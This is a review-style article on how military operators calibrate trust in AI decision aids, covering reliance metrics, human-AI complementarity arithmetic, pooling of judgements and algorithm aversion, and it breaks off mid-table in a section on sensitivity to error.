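# Trust Calibration and Repair Between Military Operators and AI Decision Aids

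## Trust, reliance and how their match to performance is measured

Trust calibration is the process by which a person adjusts their trust in an automated system to match how much it deserves. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, trace the idea to Muir, who argued in 1987 that the supervisor of an automated system has to learn how trustworthy it is and use it to that extent. Armed forces are particularly interested in this problem because they want AI systems to work alongside their people, for example in convoys where unmanned trucks follow a crewed one. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, warned that too little trust leaves capable systems unused and too much leads people to depend on limited or untested ones. They also found that few US military research programmes on AI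 studied trust in human-machine teams directly, and that most tried to build reliability and other desirable features into the machines.

Suppose an operator is about to send a search team into a building. A decision aid, a system that recommends an action or judgement for a person to accept or reject, combines thermal images with radar that senses movement through walls, and it displays "clear". The operator has watched the same images and thought something moved behind an upstairs window. Accepting the recommendation would send the team in unprepared if someone is inside, while rejecting it would lose time the team may need elsewhere if the building is empty.

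As Cancro and colleagues point out, even if an aid was right in 99% of its tests, the operator cannot tell from that score whether the current case is the one in a hundred where the aid is wrong, or whether it even resembles the cases in the tests.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The operator and the aid form a human-autonomy team, in which at least one person and one AI system or robot act with some independence towards a shared goal. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an agent's advice or actions when the outcome is uncertain. This definition derives from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who wrote about trust in general rather than trust in machines. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) set most of the field's vocabulary. They report that Mayer and colleagues' definition was the most widely accepted, but define trust slightly differently, as the attitude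 that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Trust defined as a willingness is close to an intention to act, while trust defined as an attitude is one step earlier. Under either definition, trust is a state of mind that researchers have to infer. Reliance is what the operator does with the aid, so researchers can observe it directly by recording whether the operator follows the advice and whether they leave the system in charge or take over.

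Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how far it deserves trust on a given task under given conditions. An aid can therefore be trustworthy in empty warehouses but not in crowded flats. Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability covers the skills the task needs. Integrity is adherence to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence is the fit between the trusted party's motives and that person's interests.

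Integrity and benevolence sound odd when applied to a machine, so Lee and See adapt them, along with ability, to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning how well and how predictably the aid has detected people so far. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the aid's algorithms suit the situation and the operator can understand them. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning whether the operator is using the aid for what its designers meant it to do. An aid built to find earthquake survivors, for example, may detect people very well and still be a poor guide to whether anyone is hiding.

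Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw this match as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Above the line is overtrust, where trust is higher than the system's performance warrants. Below it is undertrust, which they call distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Two patterns of behaviour often accompany these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject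 an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement that is no better or is worse.

Trust can match an aid's capability on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent aid only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular component or moment instead of the system as a whole.

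*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone study that gives an example of low specificity. Participants supervised four drones with software that recognised targets, and they could open the image to check an identification before accepting it. In one condition, the software was right 70% of the time on one drone and always right on the other three. Participants who knew these accuracy figures rightly trusted the faulty drone much less than the others. But they also gave the three perfect drones lower trust ratings, and checked them more often, than participants did when all four drones were perfect.

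What an operator can reasonably expect of an aid also depends on why the outcome is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events, such as a person walking into the building a minute after the scan, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data can supply. For example, the engineers may never have trained the aid on buildings with walls this thick. An error caused by chance is weak evidence against the aid, since a better aid might have made it too. Errors caused by missing knowledge tend to cluster in recognisable conditions, so an operator who knows those conditions may be able to spot them. Cancro and colleagues add that when a case lies far outside the training data, a high confidence figure from the aid is meaningless.

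### Questionnaires and simple counts

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. The twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale was in use long before the current generation of AI, so McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether it still works. They presented scenarios involving various AI applications and varied the systems' performance and integrity. Trust ratings rose with both, so the scale does respond to trustworthiness. They also shortened the scale to three items. The shorter version is useful because trust changes during a mission and researchers have to repeat the questions to track it, but answering twelve questions after every building would interrupt the mission.

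*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 reference guide, describes a 19-item questionnaire with separate subscales for reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions and trust itself. It also describes a scale for robots on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet specific criteria.

That second format addresses a problem that most questionnaires do not. Calibration is the match between trust and performance, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any obvious level of accuracy, so nobody can say whether it is too high for an aid that is right 86% of the time. Researchers can show that ratings rise with performance, which is evidence of resolution, but they cannot identify overtrust from the rating alone. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust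 score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Some laboratories record bodily signals instead. De Visser and colleagues found two patterns of electrical brain activity that differed between people watching a reliable algorithm and people watching an unreliable one, though a reaction to an error does not directly show what someone will decide in the next case.

The simplest behavioural measure of reliance is the agreement fraction: the number of decisions that match the aid's recommendation, divided by all decisions. It doesn't account for whether the aid was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows how much accuracy can vary at the same agreement fraction. If an aid is right in 8 of 12 two-option cases and a person follows it in 8 of the 12, the agreement fraction is 67%. Accuracy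 is 100% if the person follows all 8 correct recommendations and rejects the 4 wrong ones, but 33% if they reject 4 correct recommendations and follow all 4 wrong ones.

Agreement also doesn't distinguish influence from coincidence. An operator who already thinks the building is empty, and then reads "clear", agrees with the aid without having relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases where the person's first judgement matched the advice.

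To isolate the aid's influence on a decision, researchers ask for a judgement before they reveal the advice and then allow a revision. The method comes from older work on advice between people. It lets researchers compute the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the number of decisions that a person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number of initial disagreements. This measure does not account for whether switching was wise. It also depends on a procedure that many operators would find unnatural, since the image and the aid's advice tend to arrive together in the field. Committing to an answer first may also make people more attentive or less willing to change their minds.

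Many military judgements are quantities and not choices between two options: how many vehicles, how far away, how long until they arrive. For these, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

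An operator who counts 20 people in a compound, reads an estimate of 40 from the aid and settles on 30 has moved 10 of the possible 20, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute distances, an operator who moved away from the advice, from 20 to 10, would also score 0.5 unless the researcher checked the direction. A group in which half the people fully adopt the advice and half ignore it has the same mean weight as a group in which everyone moves halfway. Like the other counts, the weight of advice does not depend on the correct answer.

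### Why stated trust and behaviour part

Trust ratings and behaviour are only loosely related, so the choice between them is not just a matter of convenience. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

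Lee and See offered an explanation for the gap twenty years earlier. They use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so many things can intervene before it affects behaviour. An operator may trust the aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether operators use an aid. An operator who distrusts the aid may still follow it for lack of a better idea.

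People's trust in a source does not always match their use of it. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but used them less, partly because of the social barriers to approaching them. De Visser and colleagues report that people who questioned an AI agent about moral problems rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it in future.

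A finding that a design "increased trust" does not show how operators would act on that trust. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) also point out that higher self-reported trust need not go with better reliance, and they instead compare people's behaviour with whether the advice was correct.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two common measures of that sort in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They exclude cases in which the person and the aid initially agreed. They then compute the share of cases in which the person did the right thing, separately for two groups of the remaining cases.

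Relative AI reliance = cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice in which the person switched ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice in which the person did not switch ÷ all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have taken all the good advice and refused all the bad. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do this in practice, because some errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

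The measures are useful when two people rely on an aid equally often. Suppose Operator A and Operator B each disagree with the aid about 40 buildings. Each building is either occupied or clear, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement. The aid is right in 30 of the 40, and the operator's first judgement is right in the other 10. Each operator switches to the aid's answer 24 times.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Someone who always follows the aid |
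|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in the 30 cases where the aid is right | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Switches in the 10 cases where the aid is wrong | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Correct final decisions | 22 | 34 | 30 |

Operator A gets 18 correct answers by switching to the aid's recommendation and 4 by keeping a correct original answer, for a total of 22. Operator B gets 24 by switching and keeps all 10 correct original answers, for a total of 34. Both operators switch 24 times, so counting switches would not distinguish them. Operator A switches 60% of the time whether the aid is right or wrong, and would do as well on average by accepting a random 60% of the recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would give 30 correct answers, 8 more than Operator A gets. Only Operator B reaches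 complementarity, in which a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone.

The two percentages have to be read together, as shown by the 2023 experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced them. In it, 199 online volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a simple text classifier, far more limited than the large language models behind current chatbots. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group and 29.6% in the other, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance was nearly the same (69.5% and 71.9%). Stated trust was also nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in AI reliance.

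In Schemmer and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw no highlighted words switched in 29.6% of the cases where the advice would have corrected them and in 28.1% of the cases where it misled them. These similar rates suggest that volunteers were generally reluctant to switch, which helped them when the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which shows at least some sign of discernment.

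*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows advice from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the person and the AI disagree, which is 0.6 for both Operator A and Operator B. It then compares the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. If the evidence were good enough to tell every right recommendation from every wrong one, this ideal decision-maker would get all 40 cases right. Always following the AI or never following it would get at most 30 right, so using the evidence well could add up to 10 correct decisions.

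A rational person restricted to 24 switches would place them all where the aid is right and make 34 correct decisions. Both operators lose 6 correct decisions by switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Operator A loses another 12 by switching in the wrong places, the discrimination loss, and Operator B loses none. Someone who misjudges the aid's overall accuracy may only need the accuracy figure, while someone who cannot tell when the aid is right needs a better display or more reason to look closely.

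This calculation depends heavily on the assumption about the evidence. If the operators could see nothing that distinguished good recommendations from bad ones, the rational policy would be to follow the aid every time and accept a score of 30. Operator B's 34 would then be luck, and no one should expect it to be repeated over the next 40 buildings.

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by outcomes. An operator who accepts a recommendation that was 95% likely to be right has decided well even if it proves wrong, but the usual definition would then count the acceptance as over-reliance. It treats a close decision and a reckless one alike. The objection is sound for single cases, but over many cases the relative measures are still informative if the reader treats them as descriptions of results and not as judgments of each decision.

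Studies also differ in what they count as "over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that about ten count every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. About ten others follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only cases in which the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer. Percentages from the two groups are not comparable, though both are often reported as "over-reliance".

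A harder problem is that good aids rarely fail. If an aid errs once in a hundred cases, an operator may have to judge hundreds of buildings before relative self-reliance can be calculated from more than a handful of cases. Experimenters get round this by choosing cases so that errors are common. The hotel-review classifier was 86% accurate in general but 50% accurate on the reviews that the volunteers saw, and the experimenters gave them no specific performance figure. Choosing cases this way makes the measures more precise, but it also changes how trustworthy the aid is, and therefore how much trust is appropriate. Someone whose initial trust suits an 86% accurate system will appear to overtrust one that is 50% accurate.

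Most of these experiments also differ from a search team's situation. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers as participants, and 7 used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance case by case and did not track how it changed over time. All of them had a record of the right answer, which an operator often lacks. For example, when an operator rejects the aid's "clear" and sends the team elsewhere, nobody may ever learn whether the building was empty.

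Without such a record, people also find it harder to learn how far to rely on an aid. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the first with 123 psychology students, in which people discussed two-option reasoning questions with an AI assistant built on a large language model. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, though Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive.

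## What a less accurate operator can add to a more accurate algorithm

An operator who is less accurate than a decision aid can still improve on it by overriding it in the right cases. Suppose the aid in the building search judges 90% of buildings correctly and the operator, working alone, judges 70% correctly. The first column of figures below shows the expected results over 1,000 buildings if their errors are independent, meaning that the operator still judges 70% correctly among the buildings the aid gets wrong. The second column keeps the same accuracies but assumes that the two tend to be wrong about the same buildings.

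| Per 1,000 buildings | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 670 |
| Only the aid right | 270 | 230 |
| Only the operator right | 70 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 70 |
| Disagreements | 340 | 260 |
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 79% | 88% |
| Team accuracy if the operator settles every disagreement correctly | 97% | 93% |

If their errors are independent, the operator and the aid disagree on 34% of buildings, and the aid is right in about 79% of those disagreements. Out of 1,000 buildings, an operator who never overrides the aid gets 900 right, and one who always overrides it when they disagree gets 700. An operator who overrides a random half of the disagreements gets about 800 right: 630 where both are right, 135 where the operator correctly accepts the aid's answer, and 35 where the operator correctly overrides it. That is 100 fewer than if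 the operator had left every decision to the aid.

To reach complementarity, the operator has to override the aid's errors much more readily than its correct answers. Let *c* be the share of the 70 catchable errors that the operator overrides, and *f* the share of the 270 disputed correct answers that the operator also overrides. Then:

Team accuracy = 90% + (7% × *c*) − (27% × *f*)

The team beats the aid only if 7*c* is greater than 27*f*, so the operator must catch errors at more than 3.86 times the rate at which they override correct answers. An operator who overrides 10% of the disputed correct answers has to catch at least 39% of the errors. With an operator who overrides 26% of them, the team would not match the aid even if the operator caught every error. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, *c* is relative self-reliance and *f* is 1 minus relative AI reliance.

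*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If the AI is more accurate than the operator, and the team keeps every answer on which both agree, the team beats the AI only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the operator overrides it. The operator can be wrong about many buildings but has to be right in most of those cases.

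This arithmetic counts all errors as equally bad, but in a search they rarely are. Suppose half the buildings are occupied, and the operator and the algorithm are each as accurate on occupied buildings as on empty ones. When the operator disputes the algorithm's "clear," the algorithm is wrong about 21% of the time. Overriding it therefore lowers accuracy on average, but still makes sense if sending the team unprepared into an occupied building is more than 3.86 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution.

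### Shared errors and private knowledge

In the table's second column, the operator misjudges 70 of the 100 buildings that the aid gets wrong, instead of 30. This might happen if both rely on the same thermal image and thick walls hide the people inside. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.29, but the operator can now catch just 30 of the aid's errors, spread among 260 disagreements. The required ratio doubles to 7.67. Nothing signals the other 70 errors, because the operator and the aid agree about those buildings.

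If the operator misjudged all 100, choosing overrides more carefully would not help. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves a related limit. In its model, once the two partners' errors are correlated strongly enough, no rule for combining their answers can beat the better partner, even if the rule picks the answer of whichever partner is more confident.

People and current AI systems seem to share errors, at least in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human predictions with those of large language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The paper also shows that a person who knew exactly how the AI's errors related to their own could benefit from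 any new information in its answers. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of improving on their own judgement only if the errors are negatively correlated, or if the AI is good enough and their own judgement poor enough to make up for a positive correlation.

People may also overlook the correlation between their own information and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as more independent of their own than it is. As the overlap between the two grows, the assisted person outperforms both the unassisted person and the AI alone over a narrower range of AI ability. A weak AI misleads this person more than it informs them, and a very strong AI does better alone than the assisted person does.

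Facts that only the operator knows have the opposite effect. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, however good its record. In the building search, suppose the operator has heard from neighbours about 30 of the 340 disputed buildings, and the aid is wrong about 20 of these. If the operator overrides the aid only in those 30 cases, the team gains 20 correct decisions and loses 10, which brings its accuracy to 91%. The team improves even though the operator leaves 50 other errors that they could have caught, and their own accuracy is still 70%.

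An operator who disagrees with the aid needs a reason to think this case differs from those on which the aid was 90% accurate. A general feeling that the aid is wrong is not enough, since that feeling is mistaken in 79% of disagreements. People do not always make this distinction. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable.

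Designers can also choose which errors to leave for the operator. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers on a citizen-science website to judge whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains were flowing or stalled. The volunteers received advice from one of three simulated algorithms, which were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. They were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the algorithm missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms, they found the false alarms easier to reject, and their accuracy improved. Designers could similarly tune an aid for searching buildings to favour whichever error its operators are best at spotting.

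### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. Effect sizes were expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

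Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54), as in the building search. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone, an AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In the same study, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, a different AI was also right 73% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one partner would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The teams came close to that limit on birds but fell far short of it on reviews.

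Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the evidence is mixed. Inkpen and colleagues found that their most proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow the algorithm, while novices improved with its help but remained less accurate than it was. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice. Part of the explanation may simply be that people tend to keep their first answer, which does less harm when they are more accurate than the AI.

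Campagner and colleagues' data from seven clinical studies support the same conclusion. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, the assisted clinicians failed to beat it. In the other three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though by only one percentage point in one case, and the assisted clinicians did better than both.

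Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians working with a stronger AI rejected its correct advice too often. In the four studies with such an AI, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept that answer against correct advice 59% to 84% of the time. As a result, the AI was wrong in only 39% to 49% of the overrides, and overriding produces a gain only when that share is more than half. Campagner and colleagues suspect that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but clinicians whose first answer was right still kept that answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. All four studies used simulated AI, so the pattern may differ with real systems.

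Researchers have often tried to help people decide when to override an AI by displaying its confidence or explaining its answer. Neither made a significant difference to team performance in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that participants seldom had a chance to learn how to use this information. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

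When people received explanations but no such feedback, the human-AI team did clearly worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it came from only 24 effect sizes and the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies that included feedback.

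The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, and few of them used generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that people got better at working with AI or that the systems became easier to work with.

A later synthesis found no such improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are removed. Humans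 also checked only a small part of the agents' work. Still, the two syntheses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, the earlier set mostly of older classifiers and the later set entirely of generative systems.

In the newer studies, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the teams did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

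The way people work with an AI may matter as much as the display. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who worked interactively with language models from 2024 scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In a separate dataset where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong, which are the cases where an operator's override is supposed to help.

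### Operators who overrate themselves

An operator who thinks they are right 95% of the time will see little reason to defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time, even if they are actually right only 70% of the time. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested the effect of such misjudgements in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). They gave 249 online participants logic questions with four possible answers, along with advice that was right two thirds of the time. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

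People who overestimated their own score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their score accurately. The overestimators' final answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 61% for those who judged their score accurately. Following the AI on every question would have produced 67% correct answers. People who underestimated their score did best, at 72%.

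The difference is large, but the direction of causation is uncertain. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their estimated and actual scores on the same six questions. Someone who expected four correct answers and had a run of bad luck would count as overconfident. Overconfidence may well lead people to ignore an aid, but people who rejected good advice for an unrelated reason would also have looked overconfident, because rejecting it lowered their scores.

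The same problem affects the remedy He and colleagues tried. Some participants took a tutorial of four more questions, which showed the right answer and explained why their own was wrong. Afterwards, people who had overestimated themselves were right in 41% of disagreements, up from 27%, though this fell just short of the study's threshold for significance. Among people who had underestimated themselves, overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that this second group discovered how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI. But both groups would also have moved towards the average even without the tutorial, because good and bad luck tend not to last. Overall, participants who took the tutorial did not do significantly better on the final questions than those who did not, and highlighting the text behind the AI's answer did not help either.

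A military operator's accuracy record on similar cases would be a safer guide than self-assessment. Comparing that record with the aid's would require results from far more than six buildings of the same kind.

### Pooling judgements instead of giving one person a veto

An operator with a veto has to work out when the aid is wrong. Pooling avoids this by collecting the operator's and the aid's judgements separately and combining them by a fixed rule. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) tested this method on 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made from 2,133 written case descriptions. Five language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

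Each physician and each model produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight that reflected the source's accuracy. Suppose a physician ranks pneumonia first and a model ranks it second. If both have a weight of 1 and the physician did not list the model's first choice, pneumonia beats that choice by 1.5 points to 1.

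Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved all five, because people and models made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases, and groups of five physicians in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Zöller and colleagues regard the size of the improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect, because they used selected written cases rather than real patients.

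These gains depended partly on the number of possible answers. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong diagnoses rarely match, so pooling favors the correct one. A building search has only one wrong answer, so any two people who are wrong agree. If an aid that is 90% accurate and an operator who is 70% accurate were combined with fixed weights and no further information, the combined answer would always match the aid's, and accuracy would stay at 90%.

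Adding operators changes this, because several independent objections are stronger evidence than one. When a single 70% operator contradicts the aid, the operator is right 21% of the time. This rises to 38% when two operators independently contradict it and 59% when three do. A team of three that overrides the aid only when all three contradict it would therefore be right 91% of the time. A team of five that overrides it only when at least four contradict it would be right 92.5% of the time. Neither team needs an operator who is more than 70% accurate, or anyone to judge whether the aid deserves trust in a particular case.

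The operators' errors also have to be independent of each other, which is hard to achieve. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), individual participants diagnosing cancer without AI help were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting would have raised this to 75.6% if their errors had been independent, but it raised accuracy to only 70.5%.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied a less labour-intensive form of pooling, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. They simulated it with ten existing datasets, containing more than 41,000 judgements by dermatologists, endoscopists, online workers and others. In every dataset, it was more accurate, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides.

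When correct AI advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time. In the other arrangement, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the difference in accepting correct answers mattered more.

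If the second operator were also right 70% of the time, this arrangement would make the team in the building search 86.8% accurate, which is better than random overriding but worse than the aid alone at 90%. To beat the aid, the second operator would have to be right in more than 79% of the disagreements, which is the aid's own accuracy in those cases. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for this role. That would take up much of their time, because disagreements made up 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets. In the building search, a second operator would have to review 340 of the 1,000 buildings while the search team waited.

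## Why people reject better algorithms when outcomes are uncertain

People are often reluctant to accept advice from an aid that is more accurate than they are, which is one reason human-AI teams tend to do worse than a strong AI alone. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this reluctance and traced much of it to seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

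In their first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They predicted real business students' class percentiles for performance using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

One group first made 15 practice predictions and saw the model's prediction and the true result next to each of their own. A second group saw only their own predictions and the results, a third saw only the model's predictions and the results, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the accuracy of their own next ten predictions or the model's. They could not mix the two.

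The other four experiments changed the task, the payment or the human competitor. The model won in all of them.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | How much larger the human errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 in a laboratory | Business students' success | 21% |
| 2 | 206 in a laboratory | The same, but everyone saw both records | 27% |
| 3a | 410 online | US states ranked by number of airline passengers | 96% |
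| 3b | 1,036 online | The same as 3a | 93% |
| 4 | 354 in a laboratory | Business students' success, with another participant as the human competitor | 21% |

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's record and the human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. People who saw both records were still among the least likely to choose the model. The difference remains statistically clear in three of the four experiments even when counting only those who saw the model do better.

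People drew much weaker conclusions from their own errors than from the model's. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its predictions and about 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own predictions stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they saw, although their errors were larger than the model's. After seeing its predictions, people were therefore about as confident in the model as in themselves, and most people with equal confidence in both chose the human.

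Participants had money at stake, but each made only one choice, which covered all their later predictions. The experiments therefore tested whether people will adopt an algorithm, not how they treat each recommendation from an aid they already use.

### A chance of being exactly right

People are warier of algorithms in some fields than in others, and seeing algorithms make errors does not explain why. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that the reason is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each added unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The step from a perfect prediction to one off by 2 feels larger than the step from one off by 10 to one off by 12. They tested this explanation in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

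Suppose an operator needs to know how many minutes remain until a convoy arrives. An algorithm's estimate is always off by 4 minutes. A colleague's estimate is exactly right half the time and off by 9 minutes the other half, for an average error of 4.5 minutes. If the operator's felt loss is the square root of the error, the algorithm always causes a loss of 2. The colleague causes a loss of 0 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 1.5. The operator therefore prefers the colleague, even though the colleague's average error is larger.

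| How the operator weighs an error | Algorithm (always off by 4) | Colleague (off by 0 or 9) | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the error | 16 | 40.5 | Algorithm |
| The error itself | 4 | 4.5 | Algorithm |
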